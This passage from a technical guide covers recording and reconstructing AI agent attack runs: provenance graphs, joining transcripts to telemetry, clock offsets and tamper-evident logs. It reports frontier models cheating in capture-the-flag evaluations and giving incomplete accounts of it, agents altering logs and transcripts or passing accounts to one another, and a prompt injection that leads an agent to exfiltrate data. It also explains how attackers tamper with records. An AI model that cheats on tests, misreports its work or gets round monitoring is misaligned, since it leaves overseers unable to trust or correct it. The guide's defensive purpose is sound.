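Lee and colleagues observed that long-running programs spend most of their time in a loop, where they wait for a request, handle it, and wait for the next. All 94 server and desktop programs they examined had such a loop. Their system, BEEP, treats each pass through the loop as a separate *unit* and gives each unit its own node.

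BEEP first runs a program on sample tasks to find its main loops and the places where one unit leaves data in memory for another. It then modifies the program so that it logs the start and end of each unit and any such handover. In the email attack, this reduced the graph from 51 processes and 354 edges to 10 processes and 23 edges, which still included the right email and website.

A fairer test used 100 randomly chosen files from a day of ordinary use. Backward traces from these files were on average 13.5 times smaller with BEEP than without it. The modified programs ran less than 1.4 percent slower.

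Splitting a process in the wrong places is worse than not splitting it. Lee and colleagues compared BEEP with an older method that splits a process at each network read. Like BEEP, the older method made the email attack's graph smaller, but it broke the actual chain of events and dropped the email that started the attack.

BEEP's main limit is that someone has to prepare each program in advance. It treats an unprepared program as a single unit, and it can't process obfuscated programs. This hardly matters for an agent's short scripts, since a program that does one thing and exits causes no dependency explosion, but it would matter for a server or remote-control program that the agent installed and left running.

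*Accurate, Low Cost and Instrumentation-Free* describes a way to find units in Windows ETW logs by first building a model of each program's loop. The software on the range doesn't have to be modified, but somebody still has to analyse every program that matters.

### Ranking paths by rarity

Another approach leaves the graph as it is and explores the suspicious parts first. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Timely Causality Analysis for Enterprise Security*, built a tool called PrioTracker that always follows the event with the highest priority score next:

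Priority = 0.27 × rareness + 0.73 × fan-out score

Rareness is 1 for an event that the company's machines have never produced. Otherwise, it is 1 divided by a count that goes up by one for each machine and each week in which the event occurred. The fan-out score is normally 1 divided by the number of further events it leads to, so the tool leaves branches with thousands of successors for later.

Surprisingly, the weights can make the tool examine a familiar event before a new one. Suppose an event has occurred on five machines in each of four weeks and leads to two further events. Its rareness is 1/20, its fan-out score is 1/2, and its priority is about 0.38. A completely new event that leads to 50 others has a priority of only about 0.28. Liu and colleagues chose the weights automatically to uncover as many rare events as possible within an hour, and a small branch takes little time to check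 even if it turns out to be harmless.

In a test of PrioTracker, 150 machines that a company's staff used every day produced 2.5 billion events in a week. In eight staged attacks, PrioTracker found traces that older tools missed and cut analysis time by up to a factor of 100.

*NoDoze* (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) applied a similar idea to alerts. An alert about one event gives little information, so the system spreads anomaly scores along the edges of the graph and rates the alert by the combined score of the events around it. On 364 alerts at a company laboratory, *NoDoze* reports an estimated 84 percent fewer false alarms, though the conference's summary gives 86 percent. The resulting graphs were about 100 times smaller than those of ordinary tracing tools.

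Both systems need a long record of normal activity, and many ranges don't have one. If no simulated employees use the machines, almost every event is rare, including the operating system's routine jobs. If the owner builds the record from earlier attack runs, the commands the agents use most will count as normal. Rarity is also a weak signal of an attack that uses ordinary administration tools. PrioTracker scores each event without regard to its context, so a common command in an unusual place gets a low rareness score.

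### An agent's single shell

Many scaffolds keep one shell open for the whole run so that the working directory and settings carry over between tool calls. In the graph, this shell is a single process with hundreds of commands as its children.

Suppose an agent reads 40 files and then uploads an archive. The contents of all 40 files go back to the scaffold, which later sends the upload command through the same shell. A backward trace from the upload therefore reaches all 40 files, even if the archive contains just one of them.

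BEEP can split a shell into units, and Lee and colleagues showed how much this can help with human users. In one of their tests, an intruder changed the shell's command history file. Each later login read this file, so a forward trace marked 348 processes and 512 files as affected. BEEP reduced this to four processes and one file. BackTracker's filtering rules would also have shrunk the trace, but by ignoring the file that the intruder had changed.

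Splitting works less well for an agent because its commands aren't independent. The model read all 40 files, and any of them could have led it to upload the archive. The machine has no record of this influence because it passed through the model. Splitting the shell at every command therefore produces too few links, but leaving it whole produces too many.

Stolen passwords create the same gap. King and Chen pointed out that when an intruder logs in with a password stolen earlier, a backward trace stops at the login, because the intruder's memory isn't part of the log. This is common for agents, since every successful move between machines in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* relied on credentials. But unlike a human intruder's memory, most of an agent's memory is recorded, because the transcript contains the output the model had seen before each command.

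### The DARPA exercises and their labels

To test a tracing or detection method, researchers need recordings of attacks in which they already know what happened. Most of these recordings come from the Transparent Computing programme run by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. *Xanthus* (2020) describes the programme's 2018 exercise, in which red teams (people who play the attacker) spent two weeks attacking machines that ran five different provenance recorders. According to *Kairos* (2023), a separate team installed the recorders, which covered several types of system.

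A further exercise and a larger collection called OpTC followed in 2019. Researchers still rely on this material. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026), which presents a new detection method, cites all three releases, and *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026), which evaluates such methods for industrial use, cites both exercises.

The recordings are more reliable than their labels. DARPA's account of the OpTC attacks is a document with a timeline and descriptions, so researchers have to decide which log lines belong to each step. Anand and colleagues considered the 2018 data for their benchmark, but found that such datasets covered too few types of attack or had labels that weren't precise enough. Even in OpTC, which they call the largest public collection of system audit logs, they found only four usable cases of an attacker securing lasting access and two of data theft.

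Imprecise labels can make a bad detector look good. If an attack causes 30 events within a period that contains 10,000, and a researcher labels the whole period as an attack, a detector that flags everything in it gets a perfect score. An analyst using it would have to read 9,970 irrelevant events. *Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* (2018) warned against labelling an entire graph as an intrusion, because a detector might then mistake a harmless part of it for the entry point.

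*Xanthus* also reports that DARPA had not released the recordings of harmless background activity from the 2018 exercise. A detector that looks for unusual behaviour needs such data to learn what is usual. OpTC is better in this respect, as Anand and colleagues found more harmless activity in it than in any other dataset they considered.

Anand and colleagues recently concluded that provenance graphs remain hard to use in real investigations because the recorders slow machines down and the graphs take people a long time to interpret. Speed is also a problem for live alerts. Oliver, Batta and colleagues (2024) note in *Carbon Filter* that checking a single alert with provenance techniques can take over a minute.

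Chen and colleagues found a more basic obstacle when they tested whether operating-system defences, including provenance analysis, could detect a hijacked agent corrupting its own memory and settings. Broad detectors flagged much of the agents' legitimate activity, and more selective ones covered only some of the attacks. The logs did record who had changed what, but a harmful change and a legitimate one could involve the same process, file and operation, in which case nothing in the recorded event distinguished them.

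Most of these objections concern detection, where a program must pick an unknown attacker out of normal activity within minutes. Reconstructing an attack run is easier, because the evaluator knows which machine the attacker started on and doesn't need to raise an alarm in time. The evaluator can also produce better labels than DARPA's by first running the same range without the agent to record the background activity, then marking the agent's processes from the first one onwards.

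## Joining telemetry to the agent's transcript

Host records can show everything an agent's processes did to files and connections without showing why. Chen and colleagues measured this gap in 42 runs. In 21 of them, malicious text had led an agent to change its own memory or settings. The other 21 runs used the same tasks without such text. In all 42, the host records showed which file had changed and linked the change to the agent's process tree.

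In 13 of the 21 pairs, the agent had read the text, or its harmless counterpart, from a file. The records linked this read to the later change in 12 of the 13 attacks and in all 13 clean runs, so the link didn't distinguish hijacked agents from normal ones either. In the other eight attacks, the text came in a user's message or over the network, so there was no file read to link to the change.

A transcript would include the text in all 21 attacks, because the scaffold records whatever enters the model's prompt. But transcripts have gaps too. In an invented example, an agent downloads a script called setup.sh and runs it on its attack machine:

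| What happened | Transcript | Telemetry |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ran the script because a direct connection had failed | The model's reasoning, the command and the output "setup complete" | A failed connection, then the start of the script |
| The script overwrote a settings file | Nothing | The write, with the file's path |
| The script left a program running that contacts a server every minute | Nothing | The start of the program and every connection |
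| A second agent on the same machine later deleted that program | Nothing, until one of the first agent's commands fails | The deletion and the process responsible |

The scaffold received only what the script printed. If the script had printed nothing, the transcript would contain an empty result for a command that changed the machine in two ways.

### Linking a tool call to its effects

To join the two records, an evaluator needs identifiers that appear in both, and most of them have to be in place before the run starts.

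1. Give the run a unique identifier and have every collector attach it to its files or records.
2. Store the identifier of the virtual machine or container with every event.
3. Give every tool call an identifier. Next to it, the scaffold should record when it sent the command, which process ran the command, and when the output came back.
4. Assign that process and all its descendants to the call.
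5. When one of these processes connects to another machine, find the same connection in that machine's log by its addresses, ports and time. Then continue with the login session or server process that received it.
6. List the events that no call explains. They may come from ordinary background software, another agent or a fault in the join.

Step 4 is the most useful because it doesn't depend on time. If call 12 starts a background scanner that is still sending packets during call 30, process ancestry assigns those packets to call 12, whereas matching by time would assign them to call 30.

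The evaluator has to build the process tree from the log of process starts, not from a list of the processes still running at the end. When a parent process exits, Linux gives its remaining children a new parent, often process 1, and a list made after that shows only the new parent.

Process ancestry doesn't link an action to the agent when the agent gets another program to act for it. If the agent writes an entry into the machine's job scheduler, the scheduler starts the job an hour later, and the job doesn't descend from the agent's shell. The provenance graph still connects the job to the agent, because the agent's process wrote a file that the scheduler read.

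When a shell stays open for the whole run, some file writes can't be matched to commands by process. Built-in commands such as "echo" run inside the shell and start no new process, so their writes all come from the shell itself. The analyst has to match these writes to commands by time or by the file name in the command. This is fairly safe if the scaffold runs one command at a time and the clocks are synchronized.

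### Shared credentials

A process tree covers only one machine. When the agent moves to another, the analyst often has only an account, a source address and a time to link the activity there to the agent, so these have to be enough to identify a single run.

Suppose the agents in runs A and B attack the same range at the same time. Both connect through a gateway that replaces their addresses with its own, 10.0.5.1, and both find the password for "mwebb". At 14:03:07, the file server logs a login for "mwebb" from 10.0.5.1, and the session copies the customer file. Both transcripts contain an SSH command for that account, sent within the previous second, so the address, account and time don't show which agent copied the file.

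The account, address and time fit both runs, so the evaluator can't tell which agent stole the file. An agent's claim that it stole the file doesn't prove it did. If the gateway had been set to log connections, a log that maps each internal connection to its external one would identify the agent.

If each run had its own address, the server's log line would match only one run. Separate credentials help even if the addresses don't distinguish the runs, for example because both agents work through the same captured server. The evaluator could plant the password for "mwebb" in run A and the password for a different account in run B. Giving every run its own copy of the range is simpler and also stops one agent from changing another's targets.

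Chen and colleagues separated runs in a similar way. They ran their agents under a dedicated user account with few privileges, which separates the agent from system software. They also recorded only one run at a time on each virtual machine, which keeps other agents out of the recording.

Agents can undo this separation if they can leave things for each other. In the July 2026 incident at AISI, one agent left accounts on a public platform with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used them. Each account then identified the agent that created it, but not necessarily the one using it. If each run has its own machine, an evaluator can still tell which agent used an account from the processes and connections on the evaluator's own machines.

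### Clocks

The scaffold and the target usually run on different machines, whose clocks may disagree by seconds. For example, the scaffold issues call A at 12:00:01.0 and call B at 12:00:03.2. The command for call B starts 0.2 seconds later on a host whose clock is 1.8 seconds behind, so the host logs it at 12:00:01.6, after call A but before call B.

| Event | Scaffold's clock | Host's clock |
|---|---|---|
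| Scaffold issues call A | 12:00:01.0 | 11:59:59.2 |
| Scaffold issues call B | 12:00:03.2 | 12:00:01.4 |
| Command for call B starts | 12:00:03.4 | 12:00:01.6 |

The transcript contains the first two times from the middle column, and the host's log contains only the last time from the right-hand column. An analyst who matches each event to the most recent call would assign the event at 12:00:01.6 to call A. The match looks plausible because a delay of 0.6 seconds is normal.

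In general, if the scaffold issues a call at time t, the command starts after a delay l, and the host's clock is d seconds behind, the host stamps the event as

t + l − d

If the telemetry clock is behind the transcript clock by more than the delay between a call and the start of its command, the command will appear to start before the call. For example, this happens when the delay is 0.2 seconds and the clock is 0.3 seconds behind. The analyst may then assign the command to the previous call. If the telemetry clock is ahead, the last events of a call can appear to belong to the next one. Many commands start within milliseconds of the call, so synchronising clocks to the nearest second isn't good enough.

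One correction is to measure the offset. The scaffold notes its own time T₁, asks the host for the time, receives the answer H, and notes its own time again as T₂. The host read its clock somewhere between T₁ and T₂, so a good estimate is

offset = H − (T₁ + T₂) / 2

and the error is at most half of the interval between T₁ and T₂. Suppose the scaffold asks at 11:59:00.00 and gets the answer "11:58:58.22" at 11:59:00.04. The midpoint is 11:59:00.02, so the offset is −1.80 seconds, give or take 0.02. Subtracting −1.80 from the event's stamp of 12:00:01.6 gives 12:00:03.4, which is 0.2 seconds after call B.

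Clocks also drift, so the evaluator should measure the offset at least at the start and end of a run. If the offset goes from −1.80 to −1.92 seconds over two hours, the best estimate for the middle is −1.86 seconds, assuming steady drift. This estimate fails if a time service suddenly corrects the clock during the run. Chen and colleagues kept their machines synchronised with a time service and also saved paired readings of the ordinary clock and a *monotonic clock*, which keeps counting forward when someone resets the date or time. An evaluator can use such pairs to spot a jump and correct for it.

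Process ancestry corrects the error in the example without relying on clocks. If the scaffold recorded that call B started process 5120, and the log shows that process 5120 started the process that produced the event, then the event belongs to call B, regardless of its timestamp.

The analyst can also use each method to check the other. After matching a few dozen calls by ancestry, the analyst can subtract the time each call was issued from the time the host recorded its command starting. In the example, the result is −1.6 seconds. A command can't start before the scaffold issues it, so a run of negative delays shows that a clock is wrong even if nobody measured the offset. Ancestry is the better choice within one machine, but matching between machines often requires a measured offset. Investigators sometimes have to work out times long afterwards, as METR, a research organisation that evaluates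 AI models, did for the agents' actions at Hugging Face.

### Systems that join the two levels

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to collect both kinds of record on the agent's own machine. One eBPF program attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt traffic in libraries such as OpenSSL, and copies the model's prompts and responses in readable form without help from the scaffold. Another eBPF program records process starts, file openings and connections in the kernel. Both programs run on the same machine, which avoids mismatched clocks.

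AgentSight uses three signals to link a response to what followed:

- **Process lineage:** the event comes from the agent's process or one of its descendants.
- **Time:** the event happens within a short window after the response, between 100 and 500 milliseconds long.
- **Arguments:** a file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the system call.

A second language model then reads the joined log and judges whether the behaviour looks suspicious.

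In one test, an agent was asked to download and build a program. The program's instructions led the agent to a web page, where a hidden prompt made it read the machine's list of user accounts and send the list to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, covering everything from the first page request to the upload. The second model gave this log a high attack score because the upload didn't fit the agent's task. In another test, it detected that an agent was repeating the same failed search call without correcting the arguments.

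Zheng and colleagues write that the three signals together "definitively establish causal relationships", but they present only case studies and don't measure how often the links are right. Each signal has weaknesses. For example, a ten-minute scan produces most of its events long after the time window has closed, so only lineage connects them. If a script builds file names as it runs, the response contains no names to match. An evaluator could measure the join's accuracy directly in an attack run with known commands, which would be more informative than another case study.

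To measure the overhead, Zheng and colleagues timed a coding agent, Claude Code, on three tasks, with and without the tool:

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling the repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average overhead is 2.9 percent. Each figure comes from only three runs, and the model's response time varies, so the one-second difference in the code-writing task could be partly due to chance. Still, the overhead appears to be small.

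AgentSight would need changes for use in a cyber range. To save time, it drops all events outside the agent's process tree before they leave the kernel. This would lose the scheduled job from the earlier example and the work of any second agent. An evaluator who wants a full record would need to store these events and filter them later. AgentSight also reads the model's traffic, which is unnecessary when the evaluator controls the scaffold and already has the transcript. If the scaffold runs outside the range, the transcript and the telemetry come from different machines, so the clock problem applies here too.

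AgentSight links responses to actions, but it doesn't link an action to the earlier output that led to it. For example, an agent may find a password in one tool result and use it twenty calls later. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026), a system for stopping hijacked agents, requires the agent to report this link. For every argument in a tool call, the agent has to name the earlier source and state whether it copied the value, derived it or made it up.

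Such a label would connect the "mwebb" login to the call that printed the backup script. Sequeira and colleagues caution that the labels come from the agent and are "not fully trusted on their own". An evaluator could verify a copied value by searching the earlier output for it, but a derived value would be harder to verify. Asking for labels also adds instructions to the agent's prompt, which might change how it attacks. Searching the transcript for reused passwords, addresses and file names is a safer way to start reconstructing a run.

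Benchmarks for agents that carry out attacks may not store both levels. In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six AI systems on 15 web applications and on eight simulated company networks with 156 machines in total. Every trial had its own agent container and its own set of targets, so it is easy to tell which run an event belongs to.

In this benchmark, a proxy inside the agent's container sits between the agent and the model and records the time, model input, response, tool calls, token count and any errors for every exchange. It uses the same format for different agent programs, so their transcripts can be compared. The proxy records the model's request for a command and the output later sent back to the model, but not the execution itself, so the command's actual start time lies somewhere between the two.

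On the target side, a program regularly checks each machine for a marker file, which the agent is instructed to leave once it has taken control. A marker in a directory that only the administrator can write to also proves that the agent gained administrator rights. This is a good check of success because it doesn't rely on the agent's own claims. But it doesn't show how the agent got in, and it gives the time only to within one checking interval.

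Liu and colleagues list the files for each trial, which include the proxy's log, the checker's results and the agent's final report, but no packet captures or host audit logs. They observed that agents repeatedly set off decoy services and left warnings in logs. To find out which tool call caused each warning, an evaluator would have to match these logs to the proxy's log by time alone, with the problems that method has.

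Storing both levels is useful only if both are complete. Chen and colleagues accepted a run only if every required stream contained data, no collector reported lost events, and their software could name the file in at least 95 percent of the relevant file operations. All 236 of their harmless runs passed, and the software named the file in every relevant operation. They also tested four operations (writing, renaming, deleting and changing permissions) on four kinds of file, and all 16 combinations appeared in the resulting graph. An evaluator could run a similar test before an attack run by issuing a few known commands and checking that each one appears under the right tool call, though the records would still need to be protected from the agent.

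### Why the transcript needs an independent check

A model's account of a run may leave out the actions that matter most. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, examined how often models cheated in capture-the-flag tests. AISI counted a shortcut to the goal as cheating if it was outside the task's scope or against the rules. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

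Another language model read the reasoning and actions in each run and marked the attempts. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on examples that staff had found by hand. The monitor can still miss cases, so AISI treats the counts as lower bounds.

All five models tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts: 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, each model had 475 runs. With that many runs, chance could move a rate up or down by about three percentage points, so the differences among the three OpenAI models could be due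 to chance.

AISI then asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models didn't consistently acknowledge the attempts, and they described them as wrong less than 50 percent of the time. That figure measures the models' judgement rather than how often they disclosed the action, because they often reported accurately what they had done but called it allowed. AISI suggests that some of them may have genuinely misunderstood the rules.

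The written reasoning was not much better as evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 sets how much reasoning it writes for each action, and in 87 percent of its cheating cases, it wrote none for the cheating action. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the prohibited action in 40 percent of cases. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part because it didn't have full access to their reasoning. Some models discussed whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

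Transcripts are still useful, since the monitor found the cheating by reading them. The scaffold's record of tool calls is much better evidence than the model's description of them, but it still has gaps. For example, the command "sh setup.sh" doesn't show which machines the script contacts unless the transcript also includes the script's contents or output.

Both AISI's manual review and its automated monitor rely on transcripts, so they can miss the same things. Security alerts gave AISI separate evidence at least twice. One was the alert about unusual traffic on 28 July. Another came when a model tried to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure during a capture-the-flag test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve.

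An evaluator with joined records can make such a check routine. Before the run, the evaluator lists the machines and outside services that the agent may contact. Afterwards, a program compares the list with the flow records and finds the tool call behind every connection to a machine or service that isn't listed. Each of these connections needs an explanation, whether or not the model mentioned it. The same program can search the host logs for changes to files that the rules barred the agent from changing.

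This test would miss some cheating. If the rules allow internet access for downloading tools but forbid looking up solutions, a connection to a code-sharing site could be for either purpose. A decrypted capture would show which page the agent opened, and the transcript would show what it did with the contents. Someone who knows the task would still have to decide whether that broke the rules.

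## Keeping the record complete and unaltered

Comparing the flow records with a list of permitted machines reveals a connection that broke the rules only if the recorder captured it. Records usually go missing by accident, for example because a buffer filled up or a script deleted a container. But an attacker with enough control over a machine can also remove or change them.

### How records disappear by accident

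Recorders hold data in a memory buffer until they can write it to disk. If packets arrive too fast, the buffer fills up and the kernel drops the rest. When tcpdump stops, it prints how many packets the kernel dropped, but this number leaves out packets that never reached the recorder. For example, a mirror port that copies both directions of a busy link may receive twice as much data as it can pass on, and the switch then drops the excess.

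Audit events also pass through a buffer. When it overflows, the Linux kernel discards events and records how many in a counter called "lost", which the owner can read at any time. With eBPF, the collector's author may have to write the code that counts lost events.

| Cause | What goes missing | Counter or check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The recorder can't write packets fast enough | Packets from the busiest moments | tcpdump's count of dropped packets |
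| The mirror port is overloaded | Packets that never reach the recorder | The switch's count of discarded packets, or Zeek's estimate, which uses acknowledgements of data that the capture doesn't contain |
| The audit buffer is full | Host events from the busiest moments | The "lost" counter on Linux, or the lost-event count of the ETW session on Windows |
| Someone deletes a container or resets a virtual machine | All logs stored inside it | A comparison of the machines that existed during the run with those that delivered logs |
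| A log reaches its size or age limit | The oldest events | A comparison of the oldest stored event with the start of the run |
| A sensor starts late | Earlier process starts, file openings and connection openings | A search for processes with no start event and connections with no opening packets |
| A sensor stops during the run | Everything after that | A test record that each sensor sends every few seconds |

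A recorder can lose most of its records under heavy load. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, ran several host recorders through seven stress tests. QuickLog2, which builds on the standard Linux audit system, lost 31 percent of its records in one test and at least 90 percent in the other six. An eBPF recorder called eAudit lost at most 5 percent, and the researchers' own system, Nitro, lost at most about 2 percent. The tests were meant to overload the recorders, and most attack runs are less demanding, but one test used the file-search program find, which an agent looking for passwords might also run.

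A low average loss rate can hide a serious gap, because losses cluster in busy moments. Suppose a server produces a million events in two hours and loses 5,000 of them, or 0.5 percent. If all 5,000 were lost in the four seconds when the agent ran its exploit, the analyst may have no record of the most important step. The owner should therefore save the counters every few seconds, not just at the end of the run.

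Zhao and colleagues give a rule for choosing a large enough buffer. In their design, each of N processor cores has a small buffer of Sₚ bytes and empties it into a shared buffer every Tₚ seconds. A collector empties the shared buffer every Tᵣ seconds, so its size Sᵣ has to satisfy

Sᵣ ≥ Tᵣ × N × Sₚ / Tₚ

Their machine had 36 cores with 32 kB each, and the two intervals were 0.2 seconds and 1 second, which gives about 5.8 MB. They chose 64 MB, which leaves room if the collector falls behind. Emptying the buffers more often also reduces losses but slows the machine down.

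Keeping logs for only a short time is dangerous because evaluators may not notice a problem for days. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models had carried out the intrusion. A log that kept only five days of events would have lost the start of the incident by then.

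These counters omit any event that the recorder never tried to log, which may be the larger problem. In *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues examined audit systems designed to withstand an attacker who takes over the operating system. They found that these systems generated no log entries for the vast majority of attack events.

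### What an attacker can do to the records

An attacker with administrator rights on a machine can delete its logs, edit entries or add false ones. Gandhi and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls the kernel can also stop the machine from logging anything afterwards.

Human attackers often tamper with logs. *CUSTOS* (Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues, 2020) cites reports that 72 percent of incident response specialists had come across tampered logs in an investigation. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) gives the same figure as the share of investigations in which analysts found tampering, which is a much stronger claim.

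AI agents have also tried to cover their tracks. The Decoder reports that METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented such attempts among 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. The transcripts of the July 2026 intrusion also contained gaps and altered passages. In October, METR argued that developers should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure. Later that month, it reported that two outside testers had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents and had found new vulnerabilities.

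Sending events to another machine doesn't fully solve the problem, because each event first waits briefly in the operating system's memory. An attacker who gains control during this *tamper window* can still change the event. Mishra and Sekar, in *Sealing the Window*, tested exploits for three recent Linux vulnerabilities, and all of them finished within 15 milliseconds. eAudit's tamper window was close to 100 milliseconds and could last several seconds on a nearly idle machine. The events most at risk are the last ones before the takeover, which show how the attacker gained control.

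Most published defences assume that the attacker starts without administrator rights. This is realistic for the targets in a range, but an agent may have these rights from the start on the machine where its own commands run. If so, the owner can't rely on any record that stays on that machine.

### Moving records out of reach

The most useful defence is to send every event to another machine immediately. Mishra and Sekar built WinSeal, an extension of eAudit that sends events over an encrypted connection to a server where the sending machine can add records but can't change or remove them. The tamper window, the time an attacker has to alter an event before it leaves the machine, averaged between 0.7 and 5 milliseconds and always stayed below 10. The whole system, including eAudit, added 9.5 percent to the running time of demanding benchmarks. But if the network fails even briefly, events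 pile up on the machine, where an attacker can still reach them.

HardLog stores events on a separate device attached to the machine. Ahmad and colleagues found that large messages achieved up to 78 times the throughput of small ones, so writing each event separately would be slow. HardLog therefore stores ordinary events, such as file reads, in batches within 15 milliseconds. Before a program starts or a process changes its privileges, however, the machine waits until all earlier events are stored on the device. The average slowdown was 6.3 percent. WinSeal is the better choice for most ranges because it runs on ordinary Linux, whereas HardLog needs extra hardware and a modified kernel.

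A central log server can become a target, and *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023) notes that remote logging can be seen as moving the problem elsewhere. A range owner can do more about this than most companies can. The collectors can use a separate network that the agent has no route to, which also keeps telemetry traffic out of the packet captures. The account that sends events should only be able to append them. Deleting them should require different credentials, which the owner keeps off every machine the agent might reach. Ideally, the people who run the evaluation don't have these credentials either, because a faulty clean-up script can destroy as much evidence as an attacker can.

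The owner can also collect records from below the guest system. Virtual machines run on a *hypervisor*, software that controls their access to the physical hardware. It can mirror a machine's traffic and copy its disk and memory without relying on any program inside the machine. Ahmad and colleagues decided against using a hypervisor on company computers, partly because it can slow a machine by up to 20 percent. That objection is weaker for a range that already uses virtual machines.

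The main difficulty is that the hypervisor handles disk blocks and memory pages, so an analyst needs extra software to turn them back into files and processes. Containers are easier because a recorder on the host, outside the container, can read process and file events directly.

### Hash chains

An evaluator may also need to show that nobody changed the records after the run. Hashes help here because nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. In a *hash chain*, the logger uses a hash function H to compute a fingerprint for each entry from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint:

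hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the i-th log entry, ‖ denotes concatenation, and h₀ is a fixed starting value.

Suppose a file server logs three events: "mwebb" logs in from 10.0.5.20, opens the customer file and logs out. The logger computes a hash for each entry (h₁, h₂ and h₃), including the previous hash in each calculation after the first, and sends h₃ to a separate machine. If someone later changes the address in the first entry, all three hashes change, so an evaluator who recomputes the chain gets a different h₃ from the stored one.

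Anyone can compute H, so an attacker who could also replace the stored h₃ could build a new chain that passes the check. A secret key makes this harder. The logger uses a *message authentication code* (MAC), a fingerprint that only someone with the key can compute, and changes the key after every entry:

tᵢ = MAC(Kᵢ, tᵢ₋₁ ‖ mᵢ)

Kᵢ₊₁ = F(Kᵢ)

The logger computes an authentication code for each entry with a new key, which it derives from the previous key using a function F that nobody can feasibly reverse. It deletes each key as soon as it has used it. The evaluator keeps a copy of the first key, K₁, elsewhere and can use it to recompute all the later keys and the codes. An attacker who takes over the machine after entry 1,000 finds only K₁₀₀₁, so they can't produce valid codes for altered versions of the first 1,000 entries. *Accountability of Things* (2023) credits Bellare and Yee with naming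 this property *forward integrity*.

| What someone does | Does the keyed chain reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Edits, deletes or reorders entries from before the takeover | Yes |
| Deletes the most recent entries | Yes, unless they can also restore the code from an earlier point |
| Adds a false event after taking over the machine | No |
| Keeps the machine from logging an action | No |

An attacker might delete the most recent entries and restore an earlier code that matches what is left. Zhao and colleagues prevent this by encrypting the codes they store with the log. The range owner can also send the latest code and the number of entries to a separate machine every few seconds, which would reveal whether the log had become shorter.

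A more basic problem is that a log can record events that never happened. Suppose an attacker takes over the file server and makes it log a false login from 10.0.9.9. The logger adds this entry to the chain like any other, and the chain passes every later check. Those checks show only that the entry hasn't changed since the logger wrote it. Ahmad and colleagues therefore disregard all entries logged after the operating system is compromised. An evaluator with independent network records can instead check the entry against them. If the capture is complete and contains no connection from 10.0.9.9, the login entry is false.

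Accidental losses also cause trouble, because one missing entry in an ordinary chain makes it impossible to verify any later one. Ahmad and colleagues note that harmless system crashes therefore lead to false tampering alarms. Mishra and Sekar avoid this by numbering the events and deriving each key from the event's number. If event 5,012 is missing, the evaluator can still verify event 5,013. The gap doesn't show whether the machine dropped the event or an attacker deleted it, but the loss counters may help to decide. *EmLog* (2017) describes another option, which is to divide the log into blocks. Each block has its own hash chain, and a second chain connects the blocks to reveal any change in their order.

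Custos shows that protecting logs against tampering can be fast enough for busy machines. It hashes each event inside a protected area of the processor that even an administrator can't read, and signs the hashes only when an auditor asks for them. Paccagnella and colleagues report that it can secure up to 1,086,956 events per second, compared with 1,266 for earlier work on the same hardware, and that it adds 2 to 7 percent to running time. The machines also check each other's logs, so an attacker can't destroy the evidence without revealing that they did.

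Detecting that someone deleted a log is less useful to an evaluator than having a copy on another machine, because detection doesn't recover the contents. But Custos's signatures are safer to let others check than the keyed chain. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, which can't be used to forge one, whereas checking a keyed chain requires the starting key, which can also be used to forge entries. This matters if outsiders have to trust records kept by an evaluator or developer with an interest in the result.

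### Closing a run

When a run ends, the evaluator should secure the evidence before anyone resets the range, because some information is available only while the machines are running.

1. Stop the scaffold from issuing new tool calls and note the time. If the agent has reached something outside the range, cut the network connection first.
2. Measure each machine's clock offset and save all loss counters. A frozen machine can no longer answer a request for the time.
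3. Freeze all virtual machines at once. Shutting them down would erase their memory and might delete temporary files.
4. Take snapshots of memory and disks, and export the logs of every container.
5. Record the exact versions of the model, the scaffold, the range's machine images, the recorders and the detection rules, along with their settings.
6. Compute a checksum, a hash of the entire file, for each capture, log, transcript and snapshot. Store the list of checksums under separate credentials.
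7. Test whether the record is complete.
8. Reset the range only after someone has confirmed that all files are readable.

For the test in step 7, the evaluator has to plant known events during the run. For example, a small program could start a harmless process, read a file and open a connection at random times, and give each action a unique number. The evaluator then counts how many of these events the recorders stored. If they stored 188 of 200, the estimated completeness is 94 percent.

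Even if all 200 planted events are in the record, some real events may be missing. If the recorders lose each event with probability p, the chance of storing all 200 is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which falls below 5 percent once p is above about 1.5 percent. The evaluator can therefore be fairly confident that the loss rate was no higher than that. This calculation assumes that each event is lost independently, but a buffer overflow can lose many events together, so the planted events should also cover the busiest periods. The evaluator should keep them inconspicuous, because the agent may notice them, and leave them out when measuring noisiness, because they add to the recorded activity.

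### What to retain and hand over

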